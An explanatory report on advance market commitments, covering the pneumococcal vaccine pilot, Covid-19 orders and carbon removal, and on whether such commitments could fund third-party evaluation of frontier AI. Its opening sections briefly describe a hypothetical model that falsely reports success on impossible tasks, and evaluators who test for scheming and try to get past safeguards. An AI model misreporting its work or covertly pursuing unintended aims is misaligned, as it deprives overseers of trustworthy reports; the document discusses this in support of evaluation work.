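# Advance market commitments and the market for third-party AI evaluation

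## What is third-party AI assurance, and why sell it as a service?

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and reporting on the trustworthiness of an AI system or the company that builds it. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term comes from accountancy and has since spread to cyber security and quality management. Assurance is third-party when the organisation doing the work neither built the system nor answers to whoever did. Some of these organisations are businesses that charge a fee, while others are non-profits or university groups.

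Most of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. An outsider would want to know, for example, how the company tested a model, which safeguards are running and who could steal a copy. Much of this information is confidential, often for good reason, and takes an expert to interpret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information is not enough by itself. Someone outside the company has to examine the confidential material and tell everyone else what it means, much as financial auditors do with company accounts.

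### Five terms and one imaginary release

Suppose that a developer called Larkfield is about to release a new model.

An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An assessor (any organisation that evaluates, audits or certifies an AI system it did not build) might have Larkfield's model attack a simulated company network 100 times. The model reaches the payroll server in 31 runs. The assessor then gives the model 200 tasks it cannot finish, and it falsely reports success on 12 of them. Larkfield receives these results and a description of the test conditions, but the evaluation does not determine how many break-ins are acceptable.

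An **audit** checks a developer's claims, practices and controls against a stated standard, using evidence that the public cannot see. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, somebody must define the requirements before the auditor starts. Under Larkfield's published safety policy, for example, a model that breaks into the test network in more than 25% of attempts may be sold only with a filter that blocks requests for help with intrusions. The auditor reads engineering logs, interviews staff and tries the filter. It finds that the filter is running in the consumer product but switched off in a version sold to three corporate customers, and it reports that finding alongside the policy's requirement.

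**Certification** is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, system or person meets set requirements. The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) gives standards for information security and food safety as familiar examples. Larkfield might obtain a certificate that its procedures for managing AI conform to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Much of a certificate's appeal is that a customer can check it in a minute. But this certificate covers management procedures, so a customer would be wrong to treat it as an assessment of the model's hacking ability.

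**Accreditation** is an authority's formal recognition that an assessor is competent and independent. In Britain the authority is UKAS, the national accreditation service. By September 2025 it was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Larkfield's certifier, rather than Larkfield itself, would hold this accreditation, which gives Larkfield's customers a reason to believe the certificate.

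**Assurance** covers all of these activities, including the last step, in which the assessor reports the result to people who took no part in the assessment. A hundred runs on a simulated network provide no assurance if the result stays in Larkfield's files. Usage varies between authors. Brundage and colleagues prefer "assessment" as the general term and reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous work with deep access to non-public information.

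Assurance is less tidy in practice than these definitions suggest, because standards for frontier models are underdeveloped. The UK government warned in 2024 that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, acknowledges that results from different assessors are hard to compare because technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities are lacking. An auditor at Larkfield would therefore judge the company largely against promises it wrote itself, and a company can pass that kind of audit by promising little.

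Audits also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust and can speak mainly about one system. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Readers therefore learn very little from being told only that a model has been "audited".

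Results also go out of date. Developers keep changing the model and the software around it, so a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. This is one reason to think of assurance as a continuing service, more like a company's annual audit than the purchase of a measuring instrument. Assessors may also be moving into developers' offices. They have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that chief executives of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting assessors with employee-like access. The paper recommends continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter, which requires much more skilled labour than a week of testing before each launch.

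### Who relies on the result, and who pays

Any such arrangement involves a developer, an assessor, people who rely on the result, and someone who pays, though one organisation may fill more than one of these roles. The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment comes from the provider, a second-party assessment from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer, and a third-party assessment from an organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. An assessment by a consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party, so hiring an outsider is not enough to make an assessment independent.

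The relying parties want different things. A hospital group choosing between models wants to know whether it can trust Larkfield's with patient records, and a shared assessment spares it from building its own testing team. An insurer wants verified data to price a policy, and without it some insurers have excluded harms from AI altogether. A regulator wants to know whether Larkfield is following the law. Others will never use the model or hear of Larkfield, but their payroll details are on a network that somebody might use the model to attack.

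Almost none of these people hire the assessor. Outside evaluations of frontier models typically happen when the developer opts in or when it commissions and pays for the work, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In both cases the developer controls the terms, which creates a conflict of interest. The developer is also willing to pay only for its own share of the benefit.

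Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit can benefit the company that buys it by catching a fault before it becomes a costly incident, winning over cautious customers and supplying evidence in court. Larkfield will weigh those gains against the fee, the staff time, the exposure of trade secrets and the chance that an awkward finding delays the launch. It will consider the harm to a stranger whose payroll data is stolen only if something forces it to. The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, reports in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that regulation, liability and market expectations drive demand for independent assurance. Where all of these are weak, it can be in Larkfield's interest to buy less scrutiny than everyone else would like.

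The relying parties could pay for the work themselves. But a hospital that contributed nothing can read a published report as easily as one that helped to fund it, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Restricting the report to subscribers would ease that problem but keep the findings from the public. Money would not be enough in any case, because developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws this point from earlier research. Even if the hospitals pooled their funds and hired an excellent assessor, Larkfield could limit it to the interface open to any customer.

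### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum names three purposes for outside assessment, and they differ in how much independent information each yields.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Suppose Larkfield's staff had run the network test themselves and counted 24 break-ins, just inside the limit of 25. The Forum considers results near a threshold the most worth repeating. An assessor who re-ran the test might trace the gap between 24 and 31 to a scoring error or a small change in the wording of the instructions. The assessor would need a nearly identical version of the model and full notes on the original procedure, which the Forum admits are often hard to get. A reviewer can also check the work without running any tests, by asking whether the simulated network resembles a real one or merely rewards puzzle-solving, or whether Larkfield has concluded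 that the model can't do something because its testers didn't see it happen.

Robustness means testing the same safety claims by other methods, which the assessor chooses. METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, has its own tasks for measuring how well a model can carry out AI research unaided. Apollo Research specialises in detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Another method is adversarial testing, in which the assessor tries to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. A conclusion that several organisations reach by different methods is stronger than one they reach by all repeating the same test. However, outside methods vary in quality, and few people know both how to draw out a model's full abilities and how, say, a pathogen behaves in a laboratory.

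Supplementation means adding capacity. A developer without a biosecurity specialist might bring one in to design a test for internal use, or take on extra staff during a busy period before a release. This work is useful and may well make the model safer. But if the developer directs it, the ISO/IEC vocabulary would class it as first-party, even if outsiders do it. A public subsidy for "third-party assessment" that ignored this distinction would pay for part of the developers' own testing.

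The Forum's list describes what its members do or have considered doing, and it leaves the timing and depth of each engagement to the developer. The three purposes it lists do not include catching a developer that sets out to deceive, which Brundage and colleagues consider the purpose of the highest level of assurance. A hospital, an insurer or a regulator might reasonably agree with them.

### Who could supply it

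Developers test their own models. They know the systems best, need no one's permission, and don't have to share sensitive material with outsiders. But they also profit from releasing early. Brundage and colleagues describe how this puts pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off too soon. They add that close-knit teams can stop voicing doubts even when everyone acts in good faith.

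Governments could also evaluate AI systems themselves. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of this work. Public agencies struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as fast as the models change. A government that did all the auditing would also hold a great deal of power over the industry, and might use it for politically motivated investigations.

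That leaves independent organisations, for-profit or not. They can pay higher salaries than a ministry and expand more easily. Many of them can operate at once, using different methods, whereas a single state laboratory might settle on one. An assessor that works with several developers can compare them and pass good safeguards from one to another. It also has less to gain from a clean result than a developer assessing itself, though how much less depends on who pays it. Brundage and colleagues cite recent American polling in which respondents preferred evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment, and even to direct testing by government.

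The argument is reasonable, but Brundage and colleagues state it more confidently than their evidence warrants. Their leading example of outsiders finding faults that developers then repair is the work of UK AISI and CAISI, which are both government bodies. That is good evidence for outside testing, but weak evidence that private assessors would do it as well. Several of the paper's many authors also work at organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in the answer. The system the paper proposes would be only partly private, with governments setting minimum requirements, supervising the auditors and punishing negligence. No supplier of any kind has a finished product. Evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain notoriously hard to build, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI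 Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions, and experts agree on little about which risks matter most.

Still, many people who disagree about the details want more independent evaluation than there is. Developers say so through the Frontier Model Forum, which finds few organisations able to do rigorous and secure work and no clear economic model to sustain them. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that when assurers and standards specialists met in Glasgow in 2026, 52% of attendees at a workshop there named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps. People who work in assurance may simply want more customers, but the UK government, which has less commercial interest, also judged the market incentives for investing in new assurance methods to be weak.

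Governments and donors have dealt with similar markets before, where a product would benefit many people but no firm expected enough paying customers to justify making it. One of their solutions is the advance market commitment, a binding promise, made before suppliers invest in a product, to buy it or subsidise its purchase. If so many people want independent evaluation of AI, why is so little of it for sale, and can a promise to buy it change that?

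## How does an advance market commitment work?

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments (AMCs) in 2004 to encourage research on vaccines for diseases that mainly affect poor countries, such as malaria. The first AMC targeted pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to it in 2007, and Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries, launched it in 2009.

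The terms of that contract are public, and some of its designers have explained their reasoning. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviews both the theory and the pilot. All three economists belonged to the group that advised on the design, so they know the scheme well but have a stake in its reputation.

### Why a valuable product may find no supplier

A poor country may gain far more from a vaccine than the doses cost to make, but still be unable to pay a price that would cover the vaccine's development. Vaccination also slows the spread of disease, which benefits unvaccinated people who paid nothing, much as a hospital can rely on a safety report that other hospitals funded. Buyers therefore offer less than the product's total value to society.

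Suppliers may also doubt that there will be any buyers. *How to start an advance market commitment* (Works in Progress, 2024), by a founder of Frontier, a $925 million commitment to buy carbon removal, describes this problem. Many companies have promised to reach net-zero emissions, and most will eventually have to pay someone to remove carbon dioxide from the air. But for now they can meet their promises more cheaply in other ways, so a start-up that develops the technology cannot count on any of them as customers.

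Even a supplier that is sure of its customers has to worry about the price. Before a company builds a factory, it can refuse a low offer by not building. Once it has spent the money, any price above the cost of making a dose is better than leaving the factory idle, so a powerful buyer can push the price down towards that cost. Economists call this problem hold-up, and a company that expects it will build too little capacity or none.

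*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models this mathematically. Suppose a dose costs $1 to make, plus $1 for its share of the factory. The dose is then worth producing if its value to the buyer is more than $2. But once the factory is built, the buyer and the company bargain over the difference between the dose's value and the $1 it costs to make. If the company expects to keep half of that difference, the difference must be at least $2 to cover the dose's share of the factory, so the company will build capacity only for doses worth at least $3, and those worth between $2 and $3 won't be made.

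In general, let c be the cost of making a dose, k the factory cost per dose, and β the fraction of the gains from trade that the company expects to keep. The company builds capacity only for doses worth at least c + k/β, although every dose worth more than c + k would justify its cost. With β at one quarter, the threshold in the example rises from $3 to $5. As β approaches zero, the company builds nothing.

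### What the supplier has to expect

A supplier's decision to invest comes down to a simple condition:

q × (p + s − c) > I

Here q is the number of units the supplier expects to sell, p is the price buyers pay per unit, and s is the top-up, which is the AMC's subsidy per unit averaged over all units. As before, c is the cost of making one more unit. I is the fixed cost of research, trials and factories, which the supplier cannot recover if sales fall short. Uncertain demand lowers q, and hold-up and poverty lower p.

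Suppose a company must spend $400 million on trials and a factory. It expects to sell 300 million doses over ten years at $3.50 each, and each dose costs $2.50 to make. It would earn $1 a dose, or $300 million in all, so it would not invest. If the buyer later forced the price down to $2.75, the company would earn only $75 million. Now suppose a sponsor promises $225 million in top-ups, an average of $0.75 a dose. The company then expects to earn $1.75 a dose, or $525 million in all, so it invests.

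A top-up does not remove the demand risk. If the company expected to sell only 150 million doses, it would earn $150 million from ordinary sales and $225 million from top-ups. The total of $375 million is less than its $400 million outlay. The condition also ignores the fact that money received in year nine is worth less than money received in year one. And a vaccine maker may refuse a price that would cover its costs because it fears that a low price in poor countries will lead richer ones to demand the same.

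The sponsor can use this condition to estimate roughly how large the fund has to be. The fund must cover the supplier's costs that ordinary sales don't cover, until the product is cheap enough for its long-term buyers to pay for it on their own. It should also be smaller than the product's value to society. In the example, a fund of just over $100 million would have been enough, so the sponsor overpaid by about $125 million.

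Sponsors find it hard to avoid this because they rarely know a supplier's costs. The economists advising on the pneumococcal scheme interviewed people in the industry and hired consultants, but still could not narrow the range of plausible production costs by much. Kremer and colleagues argue that under this uncertainty it is safer to pay too much than too little, and they compare the pilot's price of $3.50 with a hypothetical $2. If Gavi could have used the savings to buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, the lower price would have been better only if the chance of companies refusing it was below 1.5%. If that year had cost $150, Gavi could have accepted a 25% chance of refusal.

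The calculation depends on a good estimate of what each dose is worth, which vaccine researchers can supply. A buyer of AI evaluations would probably lack such an estimate and so have less reason to be generous.

### The pneumococcal contract, step by step

The sponsors began with a specification, known as a target product profile. It listed about a dozen requirements, including safety and effectiveness in children under five, but companies could choose the type of vaccine. Sponsors can use an AMC without guessing which company or method will succeed, as long as they can describe the result they want.

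An Independent Assessment Committee then judged whether each vaccine met the specification. According to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, the drug company GSK signed a contract on 23 March 2010, but the contract was provisional until the committee approved the vaccine on 16 April. If the sponsors had made this judgement themselves, they could have interpreted the specification as strictly as they liked and threatened to reject a finished vaccine unless the company accepted less money, which would have brought back the hold-up problem.

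The sponsors also had to ensure that they could not take the money back. Donors paid their grants to the World Bank, which held the money on its balance sheet (Gavi, *How it works*). Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011) required the Bank to pay up to $1.5 billion towards eligible vaccines when Gavi asked. English law governed the deed, and disputes were to go to arbitrators in The Hague. The offer was open until the end of 2020 unless, before then, companies promised the full target of 200 million doses a year or the scheme was cancelled.

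These formalities affect the bargaining. If donors can put unspent money to other uses, every dollar of top-up costs them a dollar, and they will haggle as hard as if they had promised nothing. In Kremer and colleagues' model, a simple top-up fund that donors can divert this way gives the company no extra reason to invest.

UNICEF, which buys vaccines on Gavi's behalf, invited companies to make offers. Each company had to commit to supplying a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it received a share of the fund equal to its share of the 200 million doses. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in the first round. These were the terms of GSK's contract:

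| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Doses promised | 30 million a year for up to ten years, or 300 million |
| Share of the annual target | 30 million ÷ 200 million = 15% |
| Share of the fund | 15% of $1.5 billion = $225 million |
| Top-up | $3.50 a dose |
| Doses that earn the top-up | $225 million ÷ $3.50 = about 64 million |
| Highest price for the other 236 million doses | $3.50 |

GSK could therefore receive $7 a dose until its share of the fund ran out, which would take a little over two years at full production. After that it had to keep selling at a capped price, called the tail price. Paying the top-up first helped companies recover their investment sooner. The cap reassured governments that they could start vaccinating children without facing a much higher price a few years later. Later contracts set tail prices below the cap, reaching $2 in 2020.

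Most of the money came from Gavi and the countries receiving the vaccine, not from the AMC fund. If GSK sold every dose at the maximum price, it would receive $1.275 billion, less than a fifth of it from the top-up. Gavi paid most of the rest, and the countries contributed a copayment of $0.20 or more a dose, depending on their income. Buying the full target of 200 million doses a year for ten years at the capped price would have cost Gavi and the countries $7 billion, in addition to the donors' $1.5 billion.

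The World Bank's promise did not cover that $7 billion. Gavi's share depended on its board approving a budget for each contract. So the scheme relied on a buyer that already had a large budget and a long-term reason to spend it on vaccines. A sponsor without such a partner would have to raise much more money than the top-up required, or risk sales stopping when the fund ran out.

### Why a top-up may not buy more capacity

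An earlier version of the pneumococcal design would simply have paid a top-up on each dose until the fund ran out. Kremer and colleagues found that this can fail completely. Suppose a single company faces a $1.5 billion fund that pays $3.50 a dose. With a factory that makes 30 million doses a year, the company collects the whole fund in about 14 years, and with a factory twice that size it takes about seven. If the unspent money earns interest for whoever eventually receives it, the company gains nothing from collecting it faster, so the top-up gives it no reason to build the larger factory.

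The final design fixed this by tying the subsidy a company could earn to the number of doses it committed to supply. A company that committed to 30 million doses a year could earn $225 million, and one that committed to 60 million could earn $450 million. The economists advising on the pilot had recommended this change, so they are also defending their own advice when they present the model. The model's conclusion depends on the interest. If the fund loses value over time, a company has a reason to hurry, and even the simple top-up encourages some investment.

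A sponsor can go further and pay only if the company produces a specified quantity. Economists call this a forcing contract, and in the model it gives the strongest incentive. Kremer and colleagues liken it to the US government's 2020 agreement with Pfizer, which promised about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine if regulators licensed or authorised it. But the sponsor has to know how much it wants. The company may refuse if the quantity is set too high, and has no reason to build more capacity if it is set too low.

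### Who carries the risk that nobody buys

The pneumococcal contract required companies to supply what countries ordered, up to the quantity the companies had promised, but countries did not have to order that much. Companies earned the top-up only on doses that somebody bought, so a company could build a factory for 30 million doses a year and still receive little of its $225 million.

Gavi partly protected companies against low demand with firm purchase commitments of 20%, 15% and 10% in the first three years of each contract. If those percentages refer to the annual quantity, a company that promised 30 million doses a year could be certain of selling 6 million in the first year, 4.5 million in the second and 3 million in the third, a total of 13.5 million of the 300 million in its contract. The companies carried the rest of the demand risk and relied on Gavi's forecasts and its record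 as a buyer.

The advisers considered a much stronger guarantee, which would have let a company sell as much as it wanted up to a limit, but the final design left it out. In the model, such a guarantee can discourage investment. If negotiations over the long-term price break down, the company will keep selling under the guarantee as long as the top-up makes this profitable. The buyer still gets its vaccine, so it can hold out for a lower price later. This harms companies that already have little bargaining power. However, the model assumes that everyone knows how much vaccine the buyer wants, so it leaves out the main practical reason for a guarantee, which is to protect the supplier if demand is weaker than expected.

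In 2013, Gavi gave Pfizer a larger guarantee in exchange for a lower tail price. Pfizer cut the price from $3.50 to $3.40 per dose, and then to $3.30 from 2014. Gavi guaranteed payment of the tail price on 80% of the doses under contract for 2013 to 2015, which made Pfizer's sales much more certain. Any sponsor that is more confident of future demand than its suppliers are can offer a similar guarantee in exchange for a lower price.

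### Close and distant targets

When the donors made their pledge in 2007, a pneumococcal vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines covering the strains in poor countries were in late-stage trials. Kremer and colleagues call this a technologically close target. The product exists, or nearly does, and the difficulty is getting companies to make enough of it. A technologically distant target, such as the malaria vaccine that Kremer and Glennerster had in mind in 2004, still has to be invented.

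A fund for a distant target has to pay for research as well as factories, but it can use the simple top-up that failed to increase capacity in the earlier example. A company deciding whether to start a research programme looks at the total reward, so it may start if the fund is large enough, even if the top-up does nothing to enlarge its factory later. In the model, the company invests if R ≤ π + βF, where R is the cost of research, π is the profit it expects without the fund, F is the size of the fund and β is again its bargaining share. If research costs $500 million and the company expects a profit of $100 million without the fund, the shortfall is $400 million. If the company expects to keep only half of the fund after bargaining, the fund must be at least $800 million to cover that shortfall.

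The specification is also harder to write. Nobody can list every property that will matter in a product that does not exist yet, so a company might deliver something that meets the written requirements but is of little use. If the fund is locked and can only pay for qualifying vaccines, the sponsor may approve the purchase of a useless vaccine that qualifies and bargain for part of the money, because otherwise the money stays locked away. Kremer and colleagues suggest that a small copayment can act as a "kill switch". A country that has to pay even a few cents per dose has no reason to buy a useless vaccine, and without its purchase the company receives nothing.

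A copayment helps screen out bad products only if the buyer can recognise them. Health ministries can consult trial results and the World Health Organization. Someone who buys an evaluation of an AI model may never learn whether it was any good, and a developer that wants a favourable report might willingly make a copayment for a weak evaluation. A copayment matters less for close targets, since the sponsor can examine the product before writing the contract.

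Sponsors and suppliers also know different things at different stages of development. A company whose product is nearly ready knows roughly what production will cost and can withhold that from the sponsor, which may then overpay. When the product is still far off, neither side knows what it will cost to make. This can make a distant target cheaper for the sponsor, even though the fund has to cover research. But the researchers may know much better than the sponsor whether their approach is likely to work.

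The right number of winners also depends on how far the product is from being ready. UNICEF's first contracts used only 30% of the pneumococcal fund, and it held back the rest to attract new manufacturers and encourage lower prices. Kremer and Glennerster had originally wanted to concentrate the reward on one supplier and rely on the tail price to keep the product affordable. Having several suppliers makes shortages less likely and maintains competition after the fund is gone. But a company considering a risky research programme will be less interested if it has to share the reward with later entrants.

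Prices can also vary. *Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)*, a proposal for early-stage tuberculosis drugs, would let prices differ between countries according to the value of the treatment and what each country could afford. A drug that met more of the specification would earn more. Buyers would not have to choose between paying in full and paying nothing for a product that turned out better or worse than expected, but whoever measured the drug's value would have a great deal of influence over the final price.

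Political pressures tend to favour AMCs for products that are almost ready. A company with such a product has a strong reason to lobby for an AMC and for a specification that suits the product. Politicians may also prefer a scheme that produces results while they are still in office. Kremer and colleagues propose launching several AMCs together, so that quick successes help sustain support for more ambitious ones.

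AI assessors already test models for dangerous capabilities, and a sponsor could pay them to do more of this testing. But the two highest levels of auditing that Brundage and colleagues propose are not yet feasible, so a commitment to buy audits at those levels would have to pay for inventing new methods.

### Grants, prizes and other ways to pay

An AMC is a form of what economists call pull funding, which pays only for results, whereas push funding pays for effort in advance. Beyond that, the terminology is less settled. *The devil's in the detail* warns that people often confuse AMCs with advance purchase commitments. When Frontier's founders discussed their plans with some of the economists who had developed AMCs, one of the economists asked, "Is this even an AMC?" The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Clean Energy Demand Side Support Guide* (2024) lists AMCs as one of several tools for raising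 demand, alongside direct procurement, offtake agreements and contracts for difference.

A grant is the usual form of push funding. It pays researchers to pursue a project whether or not it succeeds, so the funder has to choose promising projects in advance and bears the loss if they fail. Grants can complement AMCs, since a small organisation may need money to develop a product long before it can earn anything from sales.

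A prize rewards the first person or team to reach a goal, as the British government's longitude prizes did in the eighteenth century. It suits an invention that the market will adopt without more help. An AMC pays for each unit that buyers purchase, so it continues to support a product after it is invented and pays nothing if nobody wants it.

In ordinary procurement, a buyer pays a chosen supplier for something the supplier can usually already provide. If a sponsor knows exactly what it wants and who can make it, Works in Progress recommends a direct contract, which takes much less effort than an AMC.

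An offtake agreement is a binding contract to buy a set amount from a particular supplier at an agreed price, with payment on delivery. The supplier can use it to get a bank loan for a factory. An AMC is an open offer to any supplier that meets the specification, although it may lead to individual offtake agreements later. Frontier spends most of its money through offtake agreements, after its staff have assessed each company's technology and prospects.

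A contract for difference guarantees a supplier a fixed price for something that already has a market price, such as electricity. The sponsor makes up the shortfall when the market price is lower, and the supplier usually pays back the excess when it is higher. This protects against price swings for a supplier that already has customers, whereas an AMC is for suppliers that don't yet know whether enough customers will exist.

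## What have advance market commitments achieved so far?

The pneumococcal AMC is the main evidence that AMCs work. Children in poor countries received a new vaccine quickly and in large numbers. It is much harder to establish how many of them would have received it without the AMC, and the same difficulty affects every later scheme.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and companies were supplying more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues report that by 2018 nearly half of the young children in the eligible countries had received all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. The largest gap was in India, by far the most populous of these countries. It started using the vaccine only in 2017, in five states.

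By 2020 the vaccine had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, about as many as the disease had been killing each year. Kremer and colleagues give the estimate of lives saved without showing how they calculated it. They credit these results to the vaccine, although people often credit them to the AMC. An estimate of the AMC's effect would have to exclude children Gavi would have reached without it.

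The vaccine was also cost-effective, at about $83 for each year of healthy life saved. This matches the designers' other figures, which put the cost of a dose at $3.50, plus an average top-up of $0.75 and about $1 for delivery, and its benefit at an average of 0.063 years of healthy life. But the estimate of the health benefit comes from a model that Tasslimi and colleagues published in 2011, when the roll-out had barely begun, so the $83 is closer to a forecast than a measurement.

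### The comparison with rotavirus

To estimate what the AMC added, Kremer and colleagues looked for a similar vaccine that Gavi had bought without an AMC. They considered six vaccination programmes from around the same time. They ruled out three because they used older vaccines, yellow fever because many rich countries did not use the vaccine, and HPV because the vaccine goes to older children. That left the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea.

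The AMC's designers divided each vaccine's coverage in the Gavi countries by its coverage worldwide for each year after its introduction. A ratio of 1 means that a child in a Gavi country is as likely to have had the vaccine as the average child worldwide. The pneumococcal vaccine approached a ratio of 1 almost five years faster than the rotavirus vaccine. Shortages of the rotavirus vaccine were also more severe, which the designers take as a sign that the AMC encouraged companies to build factories sooner.

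They then converted the difference into a number of vaccinated children. Suppose that in one year the two ratios were 0.9 and 0.5, worldwide pneumococcal coverage was 40%, and the Gavi countries had 80 million infants. The faster roll-out would account for (0.9 − 0.5) × 40% × 80 million, or 12.8 million children. Adding up the real figures for the second to the tenth year gives 67 million children. At three doses each, these children gained more than 12 million years of healthy life.

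This is a large claim, because it credits the faster roll-out with reaching nearly half of the about 143 million children the programme had immunised by 2018. Christopher Snyder, one of the paper's three authors, was more cautious in *How to Shape a Market*, a Statecraft interview about the scheme, where he called the comparison "just two data points". Rotavirus vaccine may have been scarce for reasons unrelated to how Gavi paid for it. The ratio also rises when countries outside Gavi are slow to adopt a vaccine, even if the Gavi countries move no faster.

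Still, the AMC could have been worth its cost even if it caused only part of the difference. If it caused a tenth, the $1.5 billion in top-ups bought about 1.3 million years of healthy life, at roughly $1,200 each. The World Health Organization considered a programme highly cost-effective if each year of healthy life cost less than the average income per person, which was $1,638 in these countries in 2009. A donor who could have funded a much cheaper health programme would have done better to choose that one.

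The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, also evaluated the 2020 paper. *Unjournal Evals* recommends further robustness checks on the estimates and suggests them as a project for an advanced student. The evaluators signed their reviews and knew that prominent economists had written the paper, so they may have been gentler than anonymous referees. The paper had not gone through ordinary peer review.

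### Would the vaccine have arrived anyway, and for less?

When the donors made their pledge, the vaccine was already in late-stage trials. "We can't really say that this program generated the second-generation vaccine," Snyder told Statecraft. Its predecessor sold for $180 a course in rich countries, so companies had good reason to improve it even without an AMC. The AMC probably only got the vaccine to poor countries sooner.

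The sponsors deliberately chose an easy target because a pilot needed good odds of success. Snyder explains that an AMC for malaria might have doubled the chance of a vaccine from 10% to 20%, which would have been a great success but would still have left an 80% chance of no vaccine. The pneumococcal scheme therefore provides little evidence about whether an AMC can bring about an invention that does not yet exist.

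The scheme also had a lot of money behind it. Snyder puts Gavi's spending at $3.3 billion on top of the donors' $1.5 billion, and admits that anyone would expect nearly $5 billion to achieve something. The rotavirus comparison partly answers this objection, because he says Gavi invested a similar amount in that vaccine.

By early 2020, two large companies, GSK and Pfizer, had secured about $1.24 billion of the fund. Activists objected that the price, $3.50 a dose, was more than the vaccine cost to make. The designers reply that the price had to be high enough for the companies to take part, and that a company also has to recover the cost of its factory and protect its prices in richer countries. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both took part even though one seems to have had much higher costs, and both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

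Kremer and colleagues also point out that lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose, and the US government $137. Gavi got a larger discount on this vaccine than on almost any other. But a seller with few competitors can charge far more than its costs, so it could offer a large discount from these prices and still make a healthy profit.

The roll-out could have been faster, too. Snyder recalls that supply took about five years to reach high volumes, and that Gavi worried the programme would absorb all its resources just as the financial crisis was squeezing aid budgets. The designers now think the $0.20 copayment may have been a mistake. Even if Gavi could have saved a year of healthy life elsewhere for $150, dropping the copayment would have been the better choice if it had raised the number of children vaccinated by at least 4.76%. Full participation by India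 would have raised that number by about 53%, so a 9% chance of persuading India to join would have justified making the vaccine free.

### The Covid-19 vaccine orders

In 2020 governments ordered Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work. Under a contract like the American one with Pfizer, the government committed to buy a company's vaccine if it worked and pay nothing if it failed. This commitment let the company start building capacity while its trials were still running.

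Opinions differ on whether these orders count as AMCs. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) refers to "AMC-like mechanisms" in Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme. Snyder notes that purists might call the orders ordinary procurement, since the government contracted with chosen companies instead of making an open offer to any company that met a specification.

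Analysts at the Center for Global Development (CGD), the think tank whose working group turned the AMC idea into a practical proposal in 2005, cite an estimate that the capacity to make three billion courses a year was worth $5,800 a course to the world. Buyers paid between $6 and $40 a course. With a gap that large, a government could pay several times too much for a factory and still gain more than it spent. But the estimate covers all of the capacity, and some of it would have existed without the orders.

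It is hard to tell how much the advance orders for COVID-19 vaccines achieved, because governments were also paying for research. The United States funded the development and trials of Moderna's vaccine as well as ordering doses. Pfizer took no American development money, but its partner BioNTech had a grant from the German government. American regulators authorised the two vaccines a week apart in December 2020, so we learn little about the effect of the orders by comparing the company that had more direct support with the one that had less. Both companies could also expect rich countries to pay for a successful vaccine during the pandemic, whereas sellers of pneumococcal vaccine had no such assurance in poor countries. Nagar and colleagues see great promise in AMCs but conclude that AMCs need to be combined with other measures.

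### Frontier and carbon removal

Frontier is trying to build a carbon removal industry, which barely existed when Frontier began. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched it in 2022 with $925 million, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. In 2026, Frontier announced another $915 million from a group of buyers that included Google, H&M and the AI developer Anthropic, bringing the total to $1.8 billion (*$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*).

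Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* describes two kinds of purchase. Young companies usually get a small prepurchase. Larger ones get an offtake agreement, with payment only on delivery. Deliveries have lagged far behind contracts, as figures from Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal* (2024) and Frontier's *Progress* show:

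| Date | Tonnes contracted | Tonnes delivered | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | nearly 600,000 | 1,716 | 0.3% |
| November 2025 | about 1.59 million | about 28,000 | 1.8% |
| October 2026 | 1,835,427 | 91,837 | 5.0% |

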